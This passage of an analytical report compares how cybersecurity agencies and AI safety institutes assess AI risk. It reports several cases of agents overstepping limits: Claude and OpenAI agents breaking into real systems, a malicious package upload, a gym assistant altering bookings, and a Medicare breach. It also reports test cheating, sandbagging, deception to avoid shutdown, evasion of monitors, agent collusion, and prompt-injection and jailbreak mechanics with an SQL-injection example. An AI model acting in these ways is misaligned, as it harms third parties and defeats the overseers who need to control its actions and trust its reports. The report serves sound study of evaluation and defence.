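A separate set of tests covers crimes like the hospital clerk's false bills. The institute worked with other parts of the British government to write questions that asked for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting the auditors. It reworded the questions many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The tests measure how readily a model complies with a single written question, not whether the advice would work.

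To assess autonomy and loss of control, the institute borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. One such accident might be a model copying itself to computers nobody supervises. To do that, it would have to obtain its own parameters, get computing power, install itself and keep running. The institute builds mock websites and networks where it can test each step safely.

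The safeguards team tests AI systems by trying to misuse them, and by the end of 2025 it had found a way around the protections of every system it had tested. The team gives its findings to developers, so the institute both inspects their systems and advises them without charge.

The AI Security Institute's work on societal effects is broader than the word "security" suggests. One team studies persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. Another looks at what happens when whole sectors rely on AI, for instance when many agents trade in the same market. The institute's reasons for this work include harms that have already occurred, such as chatbots influencing young people toward self-harm.

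Alignment research tries to make models pursue the aims that their developers and users intended. The AI Security Institute contributes mainly by funding it. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project announced 60 grants and, with new partners, total funding of £27 million. The institute's own researchers also work on "control", which means measures such as monitoring that limit the damage if a model is misaligned. Control is similar to BSI and ANSSI's zero trust in that neither specifies why a model might misbehave.

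### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model that passes a test has the ability it tests, at least under the test's conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have worded the task badly, given the model no tools or stopped it too early, and a more patient criminal might have succeeded. Evaluators therefore work hard on *elicitation*, which means finding the conditions under which a model performs best.

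Much of this work goes into the *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it run programs, search the web or split a task into parts. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a set of hacking tasks, and the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a success rate of 25 per cent, the institute's best scaffold needed only about 13 per cent as much text processing as an unoptimised one. In 2026 the institute reported that giving agents more computing power changes both their scores and how fast the whole field seems to progress. Any claim about what a model can do therefore applies to the model with particular tools and a particular amount of computing power.

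The institute thinks it may still underestimate what models can do, partly because developers often don't let it retrain them for a task. But it could also overestimate how useful they are, since tests leave out many of the costs and delays of real work.

The simplest tests are sets of questions. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best one exceeded their score by about 60 per cent, for a mark of roughly 61 per cent. The questions are easy to repeat with every new model, but a person who can answer them may still be poor at laboratory work.

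Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and the evaluators find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For hacking tasks, this length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The best models also improved at software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, completing fewer than 5 per cent of them in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent by mid-2025.

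These figures are now old. In 2026 the institute reported that task length in its hacking tests was doubling every few months and that the pace had increased. The pace matters a lot for planning, because over two years tasks become eight times as long if the doubling time is eight months, but 64 times as long if it is four months.

A model that succeeds at a task half the time may be good enough for an attacker who loses little by trying again, even though it would be useless in a payroll department. A test score that is too low for office work can therefore still indicate a serious threat.

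### Comparing people with and without AI

A model that scores well on biology questions might add little to what a determined person could find with a search engine. To measure how much a model adds, evaluators give the same task to people with access to the model and to people with only the internet. The first group's advantage is called "uplift", which CAISSI's draft guidance also covers.

The clearest published result concerns viral recovery, the laboratory process of producing live virus from its genetic material. The AI Security Institute asked people without specialist training to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions. Participants who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute's graders use a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing.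 To check the scale, the institute also had some AI-written protocols carried out in a real laboratory.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the number of successes by a smaller factor. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeeded with the internet alone. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to about 54 successes out of 100 with AI. If only 5 out of 100 succeeded with the internet, the same ratio would mean about 20 out of 100 with AI. In either case AI helps considerably with writing instructions, but producing a virus also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

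The institute also has some evidence on practical work. Models now give better advice than experts on failed experiments, including advice based on photographs. In internal studies, novices with access to a model managed difficult laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The model may not have caused all of that difference, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better experiments.

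Studies of political influence use similar methods, and their results are less alarming. The institute measured people's political attitudes before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion had a greater effect than size. Techniques that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

The institute then studied how people use chatbots. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users, or about 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, asking a chatbot and searching the internet increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in false information by almost the same amount. These results don't contradict the persuasion study, which tested deliberate persuasion,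 and a campaign could still build a chatbot for that purpose. The institute acknowledges that other researchers have found worse effects on belief in misinformation.

### Testing behaviour separately from ability

A model that can copy itself to another computer may never try to. In an ability test, researchers tell the model to do something and measure how well it does it. In a behaviour test, also called a propensity test, they give the model an ordinary job with an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does.

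Models have rapidly improved at the skills they would need to self-replicate. The institute's RepliBench is a set of 20 simplified tasks, such as passing an identity check at a bank or buying computing power. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and keep running. In December 2025 the institute thought they were unlikely to be able to complete all the steps in the real world, and it had no evidence of a model trying to self-replicate unprompted.

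The AI Security Institute also tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. A model that sandbagged could pass an evaluation for dangerous abilities and display them later. When told to sandbag, some models can do it subtly enough to fool automated monitors. To see whether models also sandbag without being told to, the institute had an automated monitor check over 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests. It found no model that wrote down a plan to underperform, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

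This result can't rule out rare sandbagging. If a model sandbagged in an average of one run out of 900, independently across runs, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no case in 2,700 runs. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every case, but it could miss a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons. The study covers only models up to late 2025.

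In 2026 the AI Security Institute found more evidence of bad behaviour that nobody had asked for. In July it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Such cheating is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack on a real project, the incident in which the agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer.

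Behaviour is harder to measure than ability because it depends more on the situation. A model that behaves well in a simulated office might behave differently under a tight deadline or with different tools. In April 2026 the institute described methods for studying how such conditions affect models. Evaluators also need to see what a model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

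### The American centre's narrower agenda

CAISSI (formerly CAISI) focuses on "demonstrable risks" to national security, which leaves little room for studies of voters or of lonely people's attachment to chatbots.

The centre made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for evaluations before release and joint research. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the tests take place in classified environments.

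By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers can give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. These versions matter for measuring ability because a model whose safeguards make it refuse every question about nerve agents scores zero whether or not it knows the answers.

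Outsiders learn little about these tests. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that one lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST is filling in.

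Meanwhile the administration is asking companies to arrange some of the scrutiny themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they later agreed on. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not among the six.

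### Chinese models and the problem of a common measure

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that the model was the most capable from China at its release, but behind the leading American models.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks across five areas, according to Digital Today, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. The eight months is the time between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

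The UK institute tested the same model on hacking alone and found a somewhat smaller gap. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind comparable closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On the 70 narrower tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). In July the British and American institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and concluded that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

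The results all put Chinese open models months rather than years behind. But a government would plan differently for an adaptation buffer of four months than for one of eight, and the estimate depends partly on which tests the evaluators choose. That estimate is also an average over many skills, so a model could lag by eight months overall and still match the frontier in the one skill that a particular criminal needs.

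Disagreements of this kind are practical problems that the international network of institutes can work on. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Since changing its name, the network has concentrated on how to run and interpret tests. In early 2026 its members discussed points of consensus and open questions, and they continued the discussion in Seoul in July.

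Governments can also agree on measurement more easily than on policy. Those that disagree about whether a model might one day escape control can still agree on how many times to repeat a test or how to report uncertainty. Such agreement may make the network's results more comparable, although each government must still decide how much risk it will accept.

### The objection that these risks are speculative

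Thieves steal passwords every day, while nobody has yet caused a pandemic with a chatbot's help or permanently lost control of an AI system, so a government with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on preventing theft. The British government answered this kind of doubt when it released the institute's trends report. Its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the findings as "hard numbers" for a discussion that speculation had often dominated.

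The numbers are good evidence of the models' abilities. They cover more than 30 models and several years, the institute usually ran each task ten times per model, and in many cases it gave the same questions to human experts. Sceptics who expected models to stay worse than specialists at biology questions or hour-long software tasks were wrong. But outsiders can't fully check the results, because the institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tests and doesn't name the models in its charts. It has good reasons for the secrecy, since a published test of weapons knowledge could help someone misuse that knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute mainly shared its results with government and AI companies for its first two years.

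There is much less evidence on how ability leads to harm. The study of virus protocols shows that AI helps novices with one part of a long process, but not how many people want to make such a weapon, how many of them would obtain the materials, or how often the police would catch them first. The institute warns against reading its report as a forecast. ANSSI doesn't give frequencies for its scenarios either, but the cybersecurity agencies can at least point to many past attacks.

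The institute calls loss of control uncertain but argues that it warrants attention, partly because the outcome would be catastrophic and irreversible. This is sensible up to a point, since people also insure their houses against unlikely fires. But severity alone would justify spending money on any disaster that someone can describe as terrible enough. The argument also needs some evidence that the disaster could happen, and the RepliBench scores provide a little by showing that models are acquiring several of the necessary skills.

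Evidence about behaviour was the weakest when the trends report came out, but it has grown the most since. In 2025 the institute's evidence came mainly from experiments in which researchers had told models to misbehave. A year later it also had the attempted attack on the open-source project. That attempt is still very far from a model that nobody can stop, and it happened during a hacking test, where the model's task was to attack computers. The institute has published far less about how often agents overstep their instructions in ordinary office work, which is where most people will use them.

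## Whether the threat is an outside attacker or the AI system itself

BSI's definition of an attacker requires a deliberate act, so the pump manufacturer's threat model included a competitor and a curious employee, but not the chatbot. A safety institute would add the chatbot, because an AI system can do harm that neither an intruder nor its user asked for.

The most fundamental difference between the two threat models is whether the AI system itself can be a source of danger. If only people are dangerous, a company can trust a model that nobody has tampered with and concentrate on keeping intruders away from it. If the model can also go wrong on its own, the company has to restrict and monitor it even when the rest of the system is working properly. The cybersecurity agencies moved considerably closer to the institutes' position in 2026.

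### The May 2026 guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. These five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was their first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

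The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Category | Scenario | What starts the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. Someone takes over a minor tool it uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. | An attacker |
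| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up. Someone who controls one of its components reaches billing and refunds. | An attacker |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs on request. | A malicious insider |
| Structure | Linked agents keep passing each other vague tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's invented results. | A small coordination fault |
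| Accountability | Several agents together produce a wrong result, such as a mistaken payment, and nobody can tell which step caused it. | Unclear |

Three of the five scenarios start with a person who means harm, including the one for behaviour, the category where a reader would most expect the agent to be at fault. The agencies devote only short passages to agents that go wrong unprompted, but these passages go well beyond the 2023 guidelines, which mentioned in general terms that an AI component might behave unexpectedly.

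The agencies now warn of specification gaming by name, and of "strategic deception", in which an AI system gives false information or hides its abilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which safety researchers call evaluation awareness.

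The agencies word some of their claims carefully. They describe actions that people "would interpret as" deceptive, put "awareness" in quotation marks, and attribute the behaviour to designers who optimise agents for good results on key tests. But they cite no study of deception and don't estimate how common it is, so a security team can't tell how often to expect it, if at all.

Several of the agencies' recommendations resemble the institutes' methods. The agencies advise developers to draw out an agent's full abilities, vary the timing of tests, and check regularly whether the agent can get past its monitors. They also advise operators to compare what an agent says it intends to do with what it does. The agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". However, their reading list includes no safety institute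 publications.

### Low-risk tasks and the place of AI security

The guidance's most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. An organisation can follow this advice without deciding whether attackers or models are the greater danger. But the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some readers are already using agents for more than the advice allows. For these readers, the more useful advice may be to introduce agents in stages and withdraw access after failures.

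A task's risk can also be hard to judge in advance. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant had altered the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The directorate classified this as goal misalignment and specification gaming, and repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Booking a gym class carries little risk for the user, but the harm here fell on another customer, whom the user had little reason to think about.

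The agencies also argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". This makes sense as advice about who should be responsible, since a separate AI team would have to duplicate much of the security staff's work. But it describes the risk less well, because AI systems are tested for deception and ordinary software, such as a payroll program, is not. The agencies also observe that rules designed for human staff don't always suit AI agents.

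BSI and ANSSI did not co-author the Five Eyes paper, but Germany and France aren't Five Eyes members, so their absence isn't evidence of disagreement. BSI and ANSSI's joint zero trust paper had already advised against fully autonomous operation without human supervision. BSI also describes a model that reads "order more flour" in a recipe and buys some. This comes close to the behaviour category, but the model misreads text as a command, whereas the gym assistant interpreted its task correctly and carried it out in a way nobody wanted. The two agencies recommend many of the same controls but give less attention to how a model might pursue a goal.

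### Deleted logs and disabled updates

Two examples from the guidance show how much the cause matters. In the first, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it write access across the file system. An insider without special IT rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. In the second, a company tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent turns off updates because they require restarts.

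Both companies are now easier to attack. The one without logs may be unable to trace an intruder, and the one without updates has left known flaws unpatched. The insider wanted the logs gone and needed only an agent with the right permissions to remove them, but nobody wanted the updates to stop.

| Control | Deleted logs | Disabled updates | Depends on the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission | Stops it | Stops it | No |
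| Require human approval for the action | Stops it, unless the insider is the approver | Stops it, if the approver sees the consequences | No |
| Check who is asking | Stops it | No effect, because the administrator set the goal | Yes |
| Filter out suspicious instructions | May stop it | Nothing to filter | Yes |
| State the goal more fully | Little effect | Helps | Yes |
| Test the agent for harmful shortcuts | Little effect | Helps | Yes |

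Limited permissions and human approval work whether the threat is an outside attacker or the AI system itself, which is the best argument for the agencies' approach. A company that uses both safeguards can prevent damage even if it is wrong about the cause.

Some permissions are easier to remove than others, though. An agent that installs updates can do its job without permission to change firewall logs. The agencies recommend keeping agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. But an agent responsible for uptime may have good reasons to postpone an update, for instance while surgeons are using the system. If it isn't allowed to, a person has to do that part of its job.

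Approval also works less well for the updates, because a request to delay a restart by a week looks reasonable, while a request to delete logs would look odd. A busy administrator could agree to a delay every week for a year. A fixed rule outside the agent's control, such as automatic installation after 14 days, would protect the company better than individual approvals.

After an incident, the company does need to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Dismissing the insider who deleted the logs and tightening access would deal with that incident. The agent disabled the updates with no malicious person behind it, and it would disable them again unless someone changed its goal, its permissions or the model.

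### Anthropic's models in real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The tests require a model to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In a third, an internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. The fourth incident involved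 an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less.

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment. TechSpot reported that Anthropic described a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September, Anthropic reclassified the incidents as misalignment. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could do harm.

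Anthropic based the change partly on experiments in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake about its surroundings had been the whole explanation, the attacks should have become rarer as the signs became clearer. By contrast, Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

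Security specialists have good grounds for the simpler view that these incidents were mainly failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents as from a similar one at OpenAI, which McKerchar had described as more about containment than about an attacker. Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents, but it also wants its models to behave well when other protections fail.

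The UK institute's case, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, is harder to explain as a containment failure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A security engineer could still say this was too much access, but many useful agents will need the internet.

All these cases come from hacking tests run without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own training and testing, and found no other case as severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such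 actions only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may not apply to real systems.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models left the test environment to get the solution to the benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) presented the incident mainly as a sign of growing capability, and stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. It recommended limited permissions, isolation and human oversight, along with "strong model alignment".

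The Australian Signals Directorate's comment on the gym assistant came 18 days later and used the language of misalignment throughout. Yet stealing a test's answers is a clearer case of specification gaming than jumping a queue for a gym class. This suggests that even an agency that accepts both categories has no settled rule for choosing between them. The directorate has also published an alert titled *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

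The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is more informative about how agents behave in ordinary work, because the agent's task was to research medical spending. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

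OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but told Services Australia only on 10 September, in an email to its public address for reporting security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability". Staff saw it the next day and spent several days confirming the flaw. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

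To a cybersecurity team, this was unauthorised access through a flaw in a public website, and the remedy was to fix the flaw. A safety institute would also want to know why an agent with a research task broke into a government system after it could not get another body's data. Fixing the flaw does not protect other websites from the agent.

The Australian government's own review supports the second concern. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures for malicious cyber activity were well designed, but not made for recognising or handling such a novel incident. Officials were unsure how new the case was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The department recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of both misaligned behaviour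 and cyber incidents caused by agents. It also found that cybersecurity fundamentals remain essential.

Australia plans to set up an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, and that the AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one that suggests a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it didn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, so prosecutors wouldn't have to find a human who intended the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach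 "completely unacceptable" but considered its direct effects minor.

### The AI system as an insider

Some security specialists compare a misbehaving agent to a disloyal employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make a narrower comparison, in which an attacker takes over an agent and uses it as an insider. The broader comparison also covers an agent that misbehaves without an attacker taking it over.

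An AI agent that causes harm resembles an employee who steals in several ways. The employee has a valid password and knows where the valuable files are, so defences against outsiders don't help. The agent also has legitimate access, and its harmful actions can look like normal work in the logs. Organisations have long experience of limiting the damage that trusted people can do. Banks, for example, have one clerk enter a payment and another approve it, and they keep records that neither can change, so they don't need to know which clerk is dishonest. The six agencies apply the same idea to AI by assigning planning, reading and acting to separate agents.

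The comparison is weakest when every copy of a model has the same flaw. Suppose two clerks would each approve a fraudulent payment 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will approve it 1 time in 10,000. If two copies of a model with the same error rate replace the clerks, and the same payments fool both copies, both will approve 1 in 100 and the second check will catch nothing that the first missed. In general, the chance that both checks fail is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the first fails and *q* is the chance that the second fails when the first has. For people whose errors are independent, *q* is about the same as *p*, but for copies of a model it could be close to 1.

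Anthropic's incidents suggest that one error can recur across copies of a model. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same test. These runs can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Anthropic singled them out for having gone wrong.

Anthropic showed new copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the events leading up to them. These copies were much more likely than the copy that had carried out the attack to identify a real system as real. One type of monitor read the attacking model's reasoning, accepted its claim that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident. Using a second copy as a check is therefore a partial remedy, and it is more useful if that copy sees the evidence without the first copy's argument.

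The agencies recommend that AI agents check each other's outputs, and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. They don't say that these agents should run on different models, although that would make the agents less likely to share an error. For high-stakes actions, they also require a human's approval, which is safer.

An employer can deter employees with the threat of dismissal or prison, but nobody has shown that comparable threats reliably restrain a model. Replacing a faulty agent with another copy of the same model doesn't remove the fault, and usually only the developer can retrain the model. However, the developer's correction can reach every customer, while dismissing one dishonest employee doesn't make the others more honest. Investigators can also repeat an incident involving a model many times, changing one fact at a time, which they can't do with an employee.

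Agents can also work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the Hugging Face break-in over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. The three investigated the break-in on site at OpenAI, and two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic found no such coordination in its four incidents. If agents commonly coordinated in this way, separation of duties would protect companies less, because it relies on the people or agents involved not conspiring.

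### Evidence that would settle the question

The incidents so far don't show which threat is greater, because most of them involved both a missing barrier and a model that behaved badly without it. Testers could separate the two by giving an agent ordinary work with clearly stated limits and no attacker involved, then counting how often it exceeds those limits. They could repeat the test with different permissions and models. If clear limits almost eliminated the violations, companies could treat the problem largely as one of instructions and configuration. If violations continued at a similar rate, companies would need to include the model itself among the threats they plan for.

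A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so governments also need figures from everyday use, including the number of tasks that agents carried out without trouble. If companies reliably monitored 300,000 tasks and found no violations, the true violation rate would probably be below about 1 in 100,000. Even a long list of striking incidents can't provide such an estimate, because it doesn't include the total number of tasks.

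Mandatory incident reports could help show whether attackers or AI systems themselves are the main threat, if they recorded the cause as well as the damage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, covers both incident reporting and enforceable containment, after agents escaped test environments and entered government systems. A useful incident report would state what the agent had permission to do, what its instructions were, and whether anyone had manipulated it. The cybersecurity agencies would be right to put attackers first if most of the harm came from hijacked agents with excessive access. But if agents kept finding ways around narrow permissions and clear instructions, the institutes would be right that the model is a threat in itself.

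## Whether prompt injection and jailbreaks can be fixed or only contained

An attacker can hijack an agent without a password if the agent reads something the attacker has written. The supplier who hid a line of white text in a PDF offer got the pump manufacturer's chatbot to send out the other suppliers' prices without ever logging in to the manufacturer's systems. Cybersecurity agencies and safety institutes both study this weakness. The agencies mostly tell companies to expect that someone will deceive the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. The institutes also try to make models harder to deceive, and they measure how much effort deceiving them takes.

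### One stream for instructions and data

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. When a buyer asks a company's chatbot to compare offers in PDFs, the sequence contains the company's standing instructions, the buyer's question and the text of the PDFs. Developers can label each part, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. The model may therefore follow a line in a PDF that looks like an instruction.

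Jailbreaks exploit a similar missing boundary. A developer's rules about what to refuse are partly text placed before the user's request and partly behaviour learned in training, and a cleverly worded request can override both. In a prompt injection, an outsider uses the model against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets round the developer's rules and may harm someone who has never used the model.

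Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name and pastes it into the query `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. Engineers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately. The database then looks for a customer named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

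In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. Researchers try to detect injected text, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C argues that these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

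*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the American centre CAISI, explains the mechanism in much the same way but calls it the latest form of an age-old computer security problem. The NCSC's warning is more useful to a company, because a manager who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may wait for a product that never comes.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its extensive rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. For example, a print service that can read every file might print a colleague's salary letter for anyone who knows the file's name. Engineers can fix the print service by making it check the requester's rights first, but they can't fix a language model this way because it has no reliable way to identify whose request it is processing.

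### Designing for a model that someone has deceived

The NCSC advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker directly controls every tool the model can use. For the pump manufacturer, that means an outsider sending emails in the buyer's name. The company should restrict the model's tools with ordinary program code, whose behaviour doesn't depend on how an attacker words a sentence. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

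If the pump manufacturer applied this rule strictly, its chatbot could no longer compare offers. A supplier isn't allowed to see competitors' prices, so a model reading that supplier's PDF couldn't see them either. The company could instead have a separate copy of the model read each offer, with access to nothing else, and fill in a form with the price, quantity and delivery date. An ordinary program would then check that the price is a number and put the forms side by side. A hidden instruction in an offer could falsify only that supplier's own entries, which the supplier could also do by writing a false offer. This design is less flexible, because the buyer can no longer ask an unplanned question about the small print of all the offers at once.

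BSI took a similar view early on. In July 2023 it warned about indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions arrive in outside material, and called it an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. Even leading AI providers were struggling to defend against evasion attacks when BSI published its guide to them in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The guide's suggested baseline includes minimising the model's rights to act, labelling data and actions, and giving prompts a fixed structure, as the IT firm ayedo reports in *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*.

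BSI checked that its countermeasures already exist in available tools or software libraries, so companies can apply them now. But it expects evasion attacks to develop as quickly as the models and tells those responsible to keep up with newer sources themselves, according to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from the German crime prevention congress, Deutscher Präventionstag.

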